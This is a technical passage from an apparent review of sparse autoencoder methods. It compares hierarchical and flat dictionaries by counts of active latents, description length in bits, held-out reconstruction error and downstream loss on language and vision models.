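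## The sparsity axis: counting latents and counting bits

Premise 2 of the inference requires equal sparsity, and every comparison so far has measured sparsity by counting active latents. A child picked from 16 candidates and a free latent picked from 16,384 each add 1 to that count, although the second choice carries far more information. Designers also have some freedom in deciding which latents to count. If we measure description length instead, the child takes fewer bits than the free latent.

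### Which latents count as active

Muchane and colleagues set $k$ to 32 for both the H-SAE and the flat SAE, although the H-SAE has 32 active children in addition to its 32 active parents. They plotted error against dictionary size and don't claim that the two have equal L0.

It is debatable whether every child should count toward L0, because an active parent always keeps its highest-scoring child, however low the score. In one word-vector trial, the word "Queen" activated a latent for "king" with a code of 0.53, while its child had a code of −0.0009. L0 counts each as 1. A total of 64 therefore exaggerates how much the H-SAE uses when the children's codes are near zero, but counting only the 32 parents leaves out what the children contribute. The improvement in reconstruction suggests that the children contribute a good deal on layer 20.

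Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, faced a larger version of this problem and tested how much it mattered. Their design isn't hierarchical. It gives each latent a memory, so that a topic mentioned a few sentences ago can still help to reconstruct the current token. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the new activity of latent $j$ at token $t$, the decoder works from the state

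$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)},$$

where training chooses a separate $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. BatchTopK limits the new activity to about 20 latents per token, but old activity fades slowly. On Gemma 2 2B, the average token has 22.6 newly active latents, and 559.5 latents have a non-zero state. Either number could pass for the L0 of this dictionary.

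The main results use the smaller number. To check that the other 500 or so latents weren't responsible for these results, the researchers kept only the $K$ largest values that each decoder uses, set the rest to zero and measured the variance explained again, which they call a matched read budget. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. TFA is an earlier design that adds a dense prediction from previous tokens to a sparse code.

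| Dictionary | Newly active latents | Latents the decoder uses | Variance explained, 20 largest | 40 largest | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.7 | 19.7 | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Persistent SAE | 22.6 | 559.5 | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| TFA | 20.0 | 3,677.5 | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.623 |

With all latents included, the Persistent SAE is nearly level with BatchTopK. With only 20, it is almost three points behind BatchTopK and slightly below the Matryoshka SAE. On the smaller model Pythia-160M, the gap to BatchTopK at 20 latents is under one point (0.921 against 0.929). The researchers conclude that most of the non-zero states are small leftovers, which is fair, since 40 latents recover nearly all of the full score. The test is also somewhat harsh on the Persistent SAE, because its atoms were trained to work with the whole state.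 TFA fails the test badly, although it looks just as sparse as the others when only its new latents are counted.

Nobody has published the same test for the H-SAE, but it would be easy to run. One version would drop all the children and measure the error of the 32 parents alone, which the training loss already computes. Another would keep the 32 largest contributions out of 64, whether they come from parents or children. An H-SAE's atoms can differ in length, so the ranking should use the code multiplied by the atom's length, as the researchers did for TFA. If the H-SAE, limited to 32 contributions, still beat the flat SAE, extra active latents couldn't explain its advantage, though its extra atoms still could.

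The choice of L0 levels can also affect a comparison. Cao and colleagues also compared Tree and Matryoshka SAEs of different widths. They scored them on absorption, splitting, ease of explanation and composition, and averaged each score over all the L0 levels they had trained. The Tree SAE did better, especially among small dictionaries. But these averages depend on which levels were included, and they can hide whether a different SAE does better at some levels.

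### From latents to bits

Counting bits instead of units is an old idea in this field. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 1993 that an autoencoder should look for the representation with the shortest code, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Without a requirement like this, an autoencoder could just copy its input.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs by imagining a sender and a receiver. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a sparse code for every activation, and the receiver rebuilds the activations to within an agreed error. The description length (DL) has two parts:

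$$\text{DL}=|z|_{\text{bits}}+|\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}.$$

Among the dictionaries that meet the error limit, the best is the one with the lowest total description length. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a form of Occam's razor.

For each active latent, the sender has to transmit which latent it is and how strongly it is active. Naming one of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If the strength takes $B$ bits, then

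$$|z|_{\text{bits}}\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per strength, its code takes $65\times(7+14.6)\approx1{,}405$ bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376. (The SAE explains only 93% of the variance, so the comparison favours it somewhat.)

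They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and an L0 of 1. They report that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but this figure comes from multiplying the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the index. The bound is the sum of the two, which is 2,006 bits. This dictionary still needs more bits than the SAE, but no longer more than sending the activations directly.

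The code gets even shorter if the dictionary holds only the activations in the dataset. For a billion activations, an index takes 30 bits, so the whole code takes about 37 bits per token and reconstructs perfectly. Only the second part of the description length rules this dictionary out, because the decoder contains a complete copy of the data. This is the infinitely wide dictionary from Gao and colleagues' footnote. It is useless, but neither L0 nor a bit count that leaves out the decoder shows this.

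Minimizing description length can lead to a sensible choice between the extremes of width and sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained flat BatchTopK SAEs of various widths and L0 values on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and compared those that had the same test error. Each strength took about 5 bits to encode. Wide SAEs with low L0 needed many bits for indices, and their atoms looked like whole digits. Narrow SAEs with high L0 needed many bits for strengths, and their atoms looked like small fragments or dense patterns. The code was shortest at intermediate widths and L0 values, where atoms looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Ranking by L0 alone would have selected the SAEs whose atoms were near-copies of whole digits.

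### The H-SAE and the Tree SAE in bits

The bound makes it possible to put a price on a child latent. An H-SAE with 16,384 parents and 16 children under each needs 14 bits to name a parent. Once the receiver knows the parent, naming the child takes only 4 bits. With 7 bits for each strength, the code for one activation takes

$$32\times(7+14)+32\times(7+4)=672+352=1{,}024\ \text{bits}.$$

The flat baseline with 16,384 latents costs 672 bits. So the two dictionaries compare as follows:

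| What one counts | H-SAE | Flat SAE, $k=32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Active top-level latents | 32 | 32 |
| All active latents | 64 | 32 |
| Bits per activation | 1,024 | 672 |
| Atoms | 278,528 | 16,384 |

At 21 bits per latent, 1,024 bits would encode about 49 latents in the flat SAE. A child takes roughly half as many bits as a freely chosen latent, so the fair number of latents for the baseline lies between the simple counts of 32 and 64. If the flat SAE had as many atoms as the H-SAE, each index would take 18.1 bits, and 1,024 bits would encode about 41 latents.

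These figures depend on the details of the code. The bound includes bits for the order of the active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. An unordered set of $k$ latents out of $D$ takes only $\log_2\binom{D}{k}$ bits. This saves about 118 bits on the 32 parents but nothing on the children, because their order has to follow that of the parents. The H-SAE's code then takes about 906 bits, and the flat SAE with 16,384 latents can have about 55 active latents with the same number of bits. A sender could shift the comparison the other way by replacing the near-silent children with a short "no child" signal, which would shorten the H-SAE's code.

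By these numbers, the H-SAE gives a shorter description if a flat SAE with 16,384 latents needs more than about 49 active latents (or 55, with the better code) to reach the same error. Muchane and colleagues trained their flat SAEs only with 32 active latents, so their results don't show whether a flat SAE needs that many. The H-SAE matched a much wider flat SAE in some cases, but increasing the active latents from 32 to 49 may well improve a flat SAE by a similar amount.

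For the Tree SAE, the same arithmetic favours the hierarchy. Its L0 counts both parents and children, so the comparison with TopK already uses equal numbers of active latents. A flat SAE with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 needs about 691 bits per activation. The two-layer tree has 26 active latents out of 6,144 in the first layer and 6 out of 18,432 in the second. Knowing which layer each active latent is in reduces the total to about 636 bits, because there are fewer first-layer latents to choose from.

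The gate reduces it again. If each parent had three children, the 26 active parents would leave only 78 candidates for the second layer, and an index would take 6.3 bits instead of 14.2. The total falls to about 589 bits. The gate's own share of the saving is therefore 47 bits, or 7%, and probably less in practice, since the training procedure gives more children to the parents with more total loss to explain, which tend to be the more active ones. A Matryoshka SAE with the same layers would get the first saving but not the second. (A good code for the flat SAE would also exploit the fact that some latents are more common than others, which would narrow the gap.)

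The Tree SAE had a lower error than TopK at equal L0, so measuring the code in bits increases its lead but reduces the H-SAE's.

The Persistent SAE's two possible L0 values measure different things. A receiver who remembers the previous state needs only the new activity. With 16,384 latents, sending 22.6 new ones per token takes about 475 bits, compared with 414 bits for BatchTopK's 19.7. The several hundred older states don't have to be sent again, but they matter to a person who wants to understand a reconstruction, because each one contributes to it.

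### The animal example in bits

In the earlier animal example, a parent and a child have a higher L0 than two separate latents, 0.15 against 0.10. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this example to show that a hierarchy can still have the shorter code.

The best code for a latent that is active with probability $p$ takes on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input to say whether it is active. Half of all animals in the example are birds. The sender first says whether there is an animal, and only then, if there is one, whether it is a bird:

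$$H(0.10)+0.10\times H(0.5)=0.469+0.100=0.569\ \text{bits}.$$

With separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", each active on 5% of inputs, the sender encodes the two independently, using $2\times H(0.05)=0.573$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the parent-and-child code is always shorter in such a comparison.

The difference is 0.004 bits, and even that has little to do with hierarchy. Two latents that can never be active together are not independent, and a sender who treats them as independent wastes a little space on the impossible combination. If the receiver knows that "bird" and "other animal" exclude each other, the sender only has to say which of three cases has occurred:

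$$-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.90\log_2 0.90=0.569\ \text{bits}.$$

The result must match the hierarchical code exactly, since both label the same three states with the same probabilities. A tree and a flat list of exclusive options are two ways of arranging those labels.

This comparison treats latents as switches that are on or off. Real latents also have strengths. If each strength takes 7 bits, the hierarchy has to send two numbers for every bird where the separate latents need one, and the order reverses:

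| Dictionary and code | L0 | Sum of codes | Bits, switches only | Bits, with strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child, announced independently | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.755 | 1.81 |
| Parent first, then child | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.569 | 1.62 |
| Separate latents, announced independently | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.573 | 1.27 |
| Separate latents, known to be exclusive | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.569 | 1.27 |

The third column, which assumes atoms of length 1, is included because some researchers measure a code by the sum of its values. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, treats this sum as the rate, the amount of communication that an SAE needs. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 as the rate and assume that the sender and the receiver already share the decoder, so it adds nothing to the rate. In the animal example,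 the separate latents do better on both measures, and also on the count of bits with strengths. The hierarchy has an advantage only in the switches-only column, where the exclusive code does equally well.

Mencattini and colleagues derive a rule that shows how correct atoms limit sparsity and reconstruction. Suppose the true features are orthogonal, have length 1 and are either fully present or absent, and each atom matches one of them. Under some further simplifying assumptions, L0 and the squared error then add up to a constant, the average number of features present. In the animal example, this average is 0.15. A dictionary with both features has an L0 of 0.15 and no error. Leaving out "bird" lowers L0 to 0.10 and raises the error to 0.05. The separate latents, one of which mixes the two features, reach an L0 of 0.10 with no error, which correct atoms cannot do under the rule. In tests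 on synthetic data with 20 features in 6 dimensions, SAEs constrained to have purer atoms had a worse frontier between L0 and error.

#### When bits and latents disagree

Counting bits can reverse the ranking given by L0 when two features aren't nested. Suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently. Adding a latent for both together lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. But if each latent is encoded as an on/off switch, the three exclusive latents (A only, B only, and both) take 0.954 bits per input, while the two simple latents take 0.938. The third latent is active too rarely to justify including it. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents take only 0.685 bits, so they have a shorter description length as well as a lower L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues map the boundary between these cases. They hope that such a measure could prevent dictionaries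 from splitting features needlessly.

Nested features fall on the side of that boundary that makes the hierarchy harder to recover. In the table, the parent and child take 0.755 bits when encoded independently, as an ordinary SAE's latents would be if we ignored their dependencies. Replacing the parent and child with separate latents reduces both the number of bits and the number of active latents, so a plain entropy penalty could encourage absorption.

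The saving disappears if the strengths vary. A merged atom then no longer fits every bird, so a flat dictionary also needs two numbers for each bird. The comparison is then between the first two rows of the table, which have the same atoms, L0 and error. Sending the child only after the parent saves 0.186 bits per input, or about 10% of the total with strengths. This shorter code reflects a fact about the data, that birds occur only among animals. But the saving comes from the order in which the sender transmits the code, and a flat SAE that learned the same two latents could use the same order, without a gate during training.

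### The price of the decoder and the tree

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the cost of the codes grows with the amount of data while the cost of the decoder stays fixed, so with enough data the codes dominate. How much is enough depends on the dictionary. Take 16 bits for every number in a decoder:

| Decoder for activations with 2,304 coordinates | Numbers | Bits per activation, 1 million activations | Bits per activation, 1 billion |
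|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 16,384 atoms | 38 million | 604 | 0.6 |
| H-SAE, 16,384 parents with 16 children | 190 million | 3,037 | 3.0 |
| Flat, 278,528 atoms | 642 million | 10,268 | 10.3 |

For the billion activations in Muchane and colleagues' training set, the H-SAE's larger decoder adds only 2.4 bits to each 1,024-bit code. For a million activations, the decoder would take more bits than all the codes combined. Having so many atoms therefore adds little to the H-SAE's total description length if the dataset is very large. The shared subspaces also let the H-SAE store its 278,528 atoms in less than a third of the bits that many atoms would usually need.

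For small datasets, leaving the decoder out of the bit count can change the answer. The MNIST procedure counts only the entropy of the codes. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a decoder with 1,000 atoms of 784 numbers each, at 5 bits per number, would add about 65 bits per image.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, developed a fuller way of counting for images, over a decade before anyone applied SAEs to language models. They write a set of data samples $Y$ as $DA+E$, a dictionary times its sparse codes plus a remaining error, and they charge for all three. Choosing a model amounts to minimising

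$$-\log_2 P(Y\mid M)-\log_2 P(M),$$

where $M$ stands for the dictionary and the codes. The first term is the cost of the error and the second the cost of the model. Models from a larger family cost more, because it takes more bits to pick one out. The method can then choose the number of atoms and the number of active ones by itself, where older methods required the user to set them. Ramírez and Sapiro also require that the total be smaller than that of the raw data, which catches codes that only look compact because something is missing from the bill.

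We can compare dictionaries that don't reconstruct equally well by also counting the bits needed to send the reconstruction error. Suppose the error is sent to some fixed fine precision and has a Gaussian distribution. If a better dictionary multiplies the squared error by the same factor $r < 1$ in each of $d$ directions, the error takes $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2\tfrac1r$ fewer bits. With 2,304 coordinates, this saving offsets the 352 bits for the H-SAE's children if they reduce the unexplained variance by about 19%, for example from 0.30 to 0.24. Much of the error may be noise that the network ignores, though, so it's unclear whether the bits needed to send it should count.

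The receiver also needs the tree. The H-SAE uses no extra bits for this, since each child's position in the decoder shows which parent it belongs to. The Tree SAE has to record a parent for every child, at about 12.6 bits each in the two-layer tree. For 18,432 children, that is about 232,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the bits needed for its atoms.

Because the tree takes so few bits to describe, even a meaningless link can save more bits than it adds, which is a problem for the inference. Cao and colleagues found an unreadable latent that was active on 20% of tokens. Suppose one of the latents it covers is active on one token in a thousand. Encoding the covered latent on its own takes $H(0.001)=0.0114$ bits per token. Encoding it only when the unreadable latent is active takes $0.2\times H(0.005)=0.0091$ bits per token. Over 500 million tokens, this saves more than a million bits, and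 recording the link takes about 15.

A description-length criterion would therefore accept this parent, and it would accept the pairing of time expressions with political parties for the same reason. It rewards any regularity in which latents occur together, whether or not that regularity corresponds to a category. Ramírez and Sapiro write that MDL treats probability models "not as a statement about the true nature of the data" but as a modelling tool.

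A shorter code could still support a hierarchical model in the statistical sense if the comparison were strict enough. Both dictionaries would have to reach the same error on held-out activations, and the bit count would have to include the codes, the decoder and the tree. The flat dictionary would also need a good code, one that accounts for which latents are common and which tend to occur together or exclude each other. Otherwise the hierarchical dictionary's code might be shorter only because the flat dictionary's code was wasteful, as in the 0.573 bits for the separate latents.

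A flat dictionary's code could also take various forms. Ramírez and Sapiro let the code for one sample depend on the neighbouring sample, which helps when an atom that is active in one part of an image is likely to be active in the next. The Persistent SAE exploits a similar regularity in text. Neither method involves general and specific features, so a flat dictionary with this kind of memory is a serious alternative to a tree. If the tree still gave a clearly shorter description than such alternatives, we could say that the dependencies among latents are tree-shaped. We would still have to read the latents to know whether the tree is a taxonomy, as the time-expression example shows.

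### The closest comparison: blocks of directions

As of October 2026, no published study seems to compare flat and parent–child dictionaries by description length. The closest is *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which studies dictionaries trained on the vision model DINOv3 whose latents come in blocks. A block is a group of $b$ directions that switch on and off together. When a block is active, all its directions can contribute, with positive or negative strengths. With $b=1$, each block is a single direction, and the result is a flat SAE.

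Ayonrinde and colleagues had mentioned such a design as a particularly interesting special case of their trees. It has the gate but not the difference in generality, because all the directions in a block have the same rank and none is a more specific version of another.

Fel and colleagues couldn't use reconstruction error to choose the best block size, because the error fell with every increase in the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the size of a block. They therefore compared description lengths at a fixed error, separately counting the bits for the active blocks, the strengths inside them, the remaining error and the dictionary. Naming $k$ active blocks out of $G$ takes $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ bits. For example, naming 8 active blocks out of 8,192, with four directions in each, takes about 89 bits, while naming 32 separate latents out of 32,768 takes about 362. However,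 larger blocks also add bits, because each active block has more strengths to transmit.

To decide how much error to allow, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations step by step and checked how well simple classifiers worked on them. Recognising and outlining objects hardly got worse until the variance explained fell below about 80%. Estimating depth needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. At the 80% level, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary width and every number of active blocks they tried, and the best block size was between 2 and 4. They report similar results at 90% and for all three versions of their design.

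This is better evidence about the structure of activations than a reconstruction frontier, since larger blocks were penalized for the extra numbers they used. A second measurement supports the same conclusion. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 directions, the average block effectively used only about three. If blocks had helped merely by adding capacity, we would expect them to use more of the available directions.

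In InceptionV1, an older vision model, however, one block covered curves at every orientation from 0 to 360 degrees, while individual neurons and SAE latents each responded to a narrow range of angles. The block describes a continuous property, which a flat dictionary has to split among several latents. This structure isn't a taxonomy, because a curve at 40 degrees is not a kind of curve at 30 degrees.

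The same thing might explain some of the success of the H-SAE's children. Each parent has a four-dimensional subspace, close to the block sizes that Fel and colleagues found best, and each child is one of 16 directions in it. If the feature behind a parent varies continuously, the children can approximate the variation without being subtypes. A comparison in bits could help separate the two explanations. Choosing one child and its strength takes 11 bits, while giving any position in the subspace with four signed 8-bit numbers takes 32. If activations under a parent cluster around a few subtypes, such as breeds of dog, the 11-bit code should be nearly as accurate as the 32-bit one, but it should lose much more accuracy if they are spread smoothly through the subspace.

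## The error axis: held-out reconstruction and downstream loss

A gated dictionary can beat a flat one on held-out activations even in a fair comparison, because the nesting argument doesn't cover learning from a finite sample. If the gate fits the data, there is less to estimate, so the gated dictionary makes fewer errors with the same number of examples. This advantage would be evidence for hierarchy in the statistical sense. It would be recognisable because it should be largest when data are scarce and almost gone after a billion activations.

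### The sample-size test

Train a family of dictionaries $A$ on $n$ activations, at a fixed width and L0, and measure the error on held-out activations. If training finds the best dictionary for its sample, the held-out error has two parts:

$$E_A(n)=F_A+V_A(n).$$

$F_A$ is the lowest error that the family can reach with unlimited data. $V_A(n)$ is the extra error from learning with only $n$ examples, and it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The lead of the hierarchical dictionary is then

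$$E_{\text{flat}}(n)-E_{\text{tree}}(n)=\big(V_{\text{flat}}(n)-V_{\text{tree}}(n)\big)-\big(F_{\text{tree}}-F_{\text{flat}}\big).$$

Under the conditions of the nesting argument, the last bracket can't be negative, so any lead must come from the first bracket and can't exceed $V_{\text{flat}}(n)$.

In many statistical models, $V$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Suppose that at 10 million activations, $V$ is 0.10 of the variance for the flat dictionary and 0.06 for the gated one (these numbers are invented). The table shows the gated dictionary's lead if the gate fits the data, and if it doesn't and raises the lowest possible error by 0.01. In the last column, the gate has no effect on $V$, but flat training always ends 0.02 above its minimum.

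| Training activations | Gate fits | Gate doesn't fit | Flat training gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.004 | −0.006 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 0.0004 | −0.0096 | 0.020 |

If a hierarchical dictionary has lower held-out error after training on a small sample, that is weak evidence of hierarchy by itself, since almost any restriction reduces overfitting. Higher error after training on a large sample doesn't refute hierarchy either. At equal L0, a flat dictionary can save active latents through absorption, so even a correct tree may have a higher minimum error. The curve of error against training sample size is most useful for ruling out reduced overfitting as the cause of a lead. If the lead is the same at 10 million and at a billion activations, it has some other cause, such as extra atoms or a better encoder.

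Checkpoints from a single training run can't produce this curve, because the number of examples and the number of training steps increase together. A fair comparison would repeat the smaller samples until every dictionary has had the same number of steps, and use a separate validation set to decide when to stop.

Once the atoms are fixed, the nesting argument still holds for every new activation, so a gated dictionary can outperform a flat one on new data only if its training produced better atoms or a better encoder.

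### Fewer allowed patterns, fewer measurements

The idea that a tree saves data is older than SAEs. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, worked it out for compressive sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from fewer measurements than it has coordinates. The signal has $N$ coefficients, of which only $K$ are non-zero, and each of the $M$ measurements is a random weighted sum of them. A bound that they take from earlier work says how many measurements are enough to keep different signals distinguishable:

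$$M\ge\frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\Big(\ln(2m_K)+K\ln\frac{12}{\delta}+t\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable distortion, $c$ is a constant, and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. The signal's structure enters only through $m_K$, the number of allowed supports (sets of positions where coefficients may be non-zero).

Without a tree, any $K$ of the $N$ positions are possible, so $\ln m_K$ is about $K\ln(N/K)+K$, and $M$ has to be of order $K\log(N/K)$. Now arrange the coefficients in a binary tree and let a coefficient be non-zero only if its parent is. Baraniuk and colleagues show that at most $(2e)^K/(K+1)$ supports remain. The logarithm of that number is below $1.7K$, so $M$ of order $K$ is enough, however long the signal is. For $N=1{,}024$ and $K=26$, the tree reduces the number of supports from about $3\times10^{51}$ to at most $5\times10^{17}$. (In base 2, the logarithm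 of $m_K$ is the number of bits needed to name the active latents, so this saving and the shorter code of a gated dictionary have the same origin.)

Their simulations agreed with the theory. On signals made of five cubic pieces, an algorithm that used the tree recovered the signal almost perfectly from $3K$ measurements, while the same algorithm without the tree needed $5K$. Doubling the signal's length added about $K$ measurements for the standard algorithm and none for the tree version. But if no tree approximates the signal well, the guarantee again requires the usual number of measurements, and the error stays within a constant factor of the best tree-shaped approximation's error. More measurements can't remove that error, which corresponds to the higher $F_{\text{tree}}$ of a gate that doesn't fit.

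In this theory, a measurement is one more piece of information about the same signal, not another training example, and the researchers know the basis and the tree in advance. The closest equivalent in an SAE is a coordinate of the activation, if we treat the activation as a set of measurements of a longer sparse code. With 50 active latents out of 32,768, $K\ln(N/K)$ is about 324, while an activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates. If we ignore constants and the fact that learned atoms are not random directions, a flat dictionary may already have enough coordinates to identify its code. The theory therefore supports the principle that fewer allowed patterns require less information, but it gives no sample size at which a hierarchical SAE's lead should disappear.

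### Image patches with missing pixels

Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, learned the atoms as well, and compared tree-shaped dictionaries with flat ones of the same size. The researchers chose the shape of the tree and required every active atom's ancestors to be active too. To enforce this, they minimised

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-D\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{g}\omega_g\lVert\alpha_g\rVert,$$

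where $\alpha$ is the code and each group $g$ contains one atom and all its descendants. The penalty can switch off a whole group at once, and then everything below that atom is off as well.

In the image experiments, $\lVert\alpha_g\rVert$ was the largest absolute value in the group and all weights $\omega_g$ were 1. For a parent with code $a$ and a single child with code $b$, both non-negative, the penalty is $\max(a,b)+b$. If the child alone is active at strength 1, the penalty is 2, and it stays at 2 when the parent is added at strength 1. An active child's parent adds nothing to the penalty as long as the parent's code is no larger than the child's, whereas L0 and the usual penalty on the sum of the codes both increase when the parent is added.

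Jenatton and colleagues used 100,000 patches of $8\times8$ pixels from natural photographs: 50,000 for training and 25,000 each for validation and testing. They trained on complete patches, then hid some pixels of each test patch, fitted a code to the visible ones and used it to fill in the rest. The table gives the squared error multiplied by 100, averaged over four runs with different starting points:

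| Pixels hidden | Flat | Tree | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4.1% |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 4.6% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 8.6% |

The standard deviations were at most 0.3, so the differences are much larger than the random variation. The tree helped most when the fewest pixels were visible, as the theory suggests. With 90% of the pixels hidden, about six remain, and a dictionary with up to 401 atoms can fit six numbers in many ways, most of which the tree excludes. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) also concludes that hierarchy helps reconstruct patches when there is a lot of noise.

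This is the best experimental precedent for a hierarchical win on held-out data, but its test patches were only partly visible. The table varies how much of each test patch is visible and keeps the training set at 50,000 patches. An SAE's encoder receives the complete activation and is scored on that same activation, so the main reason for the tree's success at 90% doesn't apply to SAEs. Jenatton and colleagues also tuned the penalty separately for each dictionary and didn't hold L0 equal.

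The tree did not help on every kind of data. Classifiers using flat and tree-shaped dictionaries learned from 1,000 examples were about equally accurate on newsgroup postings. The paper also points out that learned atoms "self-organize" to match whatever tree the penalty imposes. In its image dictionaries, smooth patterns often settled near the root and fine detail near the leaves, partly because of the penalty.

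### At hundreds of millions of activations

The flat dictionary's learning curve limits how much a gate could save, because the lead can't exceed $V_{\text{flat}}(n)$. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) doubled the training data of ordinary flat SAEs on GPT-2 small from about 410 million to 820 million tokens and found no noticeable improvement in the frontier between L0 and downstream loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, tested checkpoints between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found that many scores were close to their final values by 50 million. A flat SAE that hardly improves with more data probably has a small $V_{\text{flat}}$, although it could also have stopped improving because training got stuck.

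The H-SAE's training set was even larger, at a billion activations. In the version with 262,144 child latents, each child was active about 120,000 times on average, so data efficiency probably doesn't explain the H-SAE's lead over the smaller flat SAE. There are two caveats. The activations are less varied than a billion independently sampled ones would be, because Muchane and colleagues took up to 256 consecutive tokens from each article. Also, a child that is active once in ten million tokens has only 100 examples, and a correct parent might still help there. A sample-size test should therefore report the error on rare concepts separately.

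Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs started behind BatchTopK SAEs on downstream loss and caught up. This is weak evidence against the idea that their general latents make them more data-efficient, because we would then expect them to lead early and lose the lead later.

### The downstream-loss score

Karvonen and colleagues turn downstream loss into a score by comparing three runs of the network on the same text. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is its ordinary prediction loss (cross-entropy), $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with a vector of zeros there:

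$$\text{score}=\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction did not raise the loss on average, and 0 means that it was no better than replacing the activations with zeros. For one network, layer and test set, $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$ are constants, so the score ranks dictionaries exactly as the raw loss does. But zeros raise the loss so much that good dictionaries all score near 1. Braun and colleagues measured a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small, and two of their SAEs raised it by 0.228 and 0.099. If zeros gave a loss of 10 (an invented figure), the scores would be 0.967 and 0.986, though the first SAE raised the loss more than twice as much as the second. This is why Muchane and colleagues plot one minus the score.

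Cross-entropy only concerns the word that actually comes next. The suite also has a version based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's whole distribution over next words has moved. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes this version as

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{with SAE})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{with zeros})}.$$

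A reconstruction that makes some predictions better and others worse can have a good cross-entropy score, but the KL version penalises both changes.

### Why the two errors can disagree

Let $e=\hat{x}-x$ be the reconstruction error. Squared error adds up $e_i^2$ over all directions with equal weight. For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,e^{\top}G(x)\,e,$$

where the matrix $G(x)$ describes how sensitive the network's predictions are to each direction. Suppose that the network is 100 times as sensitive to the first of two directions as to the second. One dictionary leaves an error of $(0.1,\,0)$ and another leaves $(0,\,0.5)$. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, but with the sensitivities as weights they become 1 and 0.25. The dictionary with 25 times the squared error does a quarter of the harm.

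Braun and colleagues trained flat SAEs to exploit this. Their end-to-end SAE is trained to minimise the KL divergence from the network's original output plus a sparsity penalty, with no term for the error in the activation. At equal L0, it raised the network's loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE did. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69.4 active latents to keep the increase to about 0.145, and an end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. Neither SAE had parent and child latents or nested losses, so a large improvement in downstream loss at equal L0 can come entirely from changing which errors the training penalises.

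The end-to-end SAE reconstructed later layers' activations much worse, even though the final predictions were similar, so the network had evidently computed those predictions differently. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of SAE with an extra penalty on errors in all later layers. It kept most of the reduction in L0 (36.8 active latents, with a loss increase of 0.125), and its later activations stayed close to the original ones. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that end-to-end SAEs had notably worse absorption scores than ordinary SAEs with comparable cross-entropy.

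The nesting argument doesn't rule out a hierarchical dictionary beating a flat one on downstream loss, because training usually minimises squared error. If both dictionaries minimised the KL divergence, the argument would apply to that measure too. A useful check would be to fine-tune both briefly on the KL divergence and see whether the hierarchical one still does better.

#### Which readouts survive

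Equal squared error also leaves open what other researchers can still read from a reconstruction. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this with linear readouts, which predict some property of the input from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. For a matrix $X$ with one activation per row, the predictions of the best readout for a target $y$ are $K_Xy$, where

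$$K_X=X(X^{\top}X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The distortion for that target is $\lVert K_Xy-K_{\hat X}y\rVert^2$, with a new readout fitted to the reconstruction.

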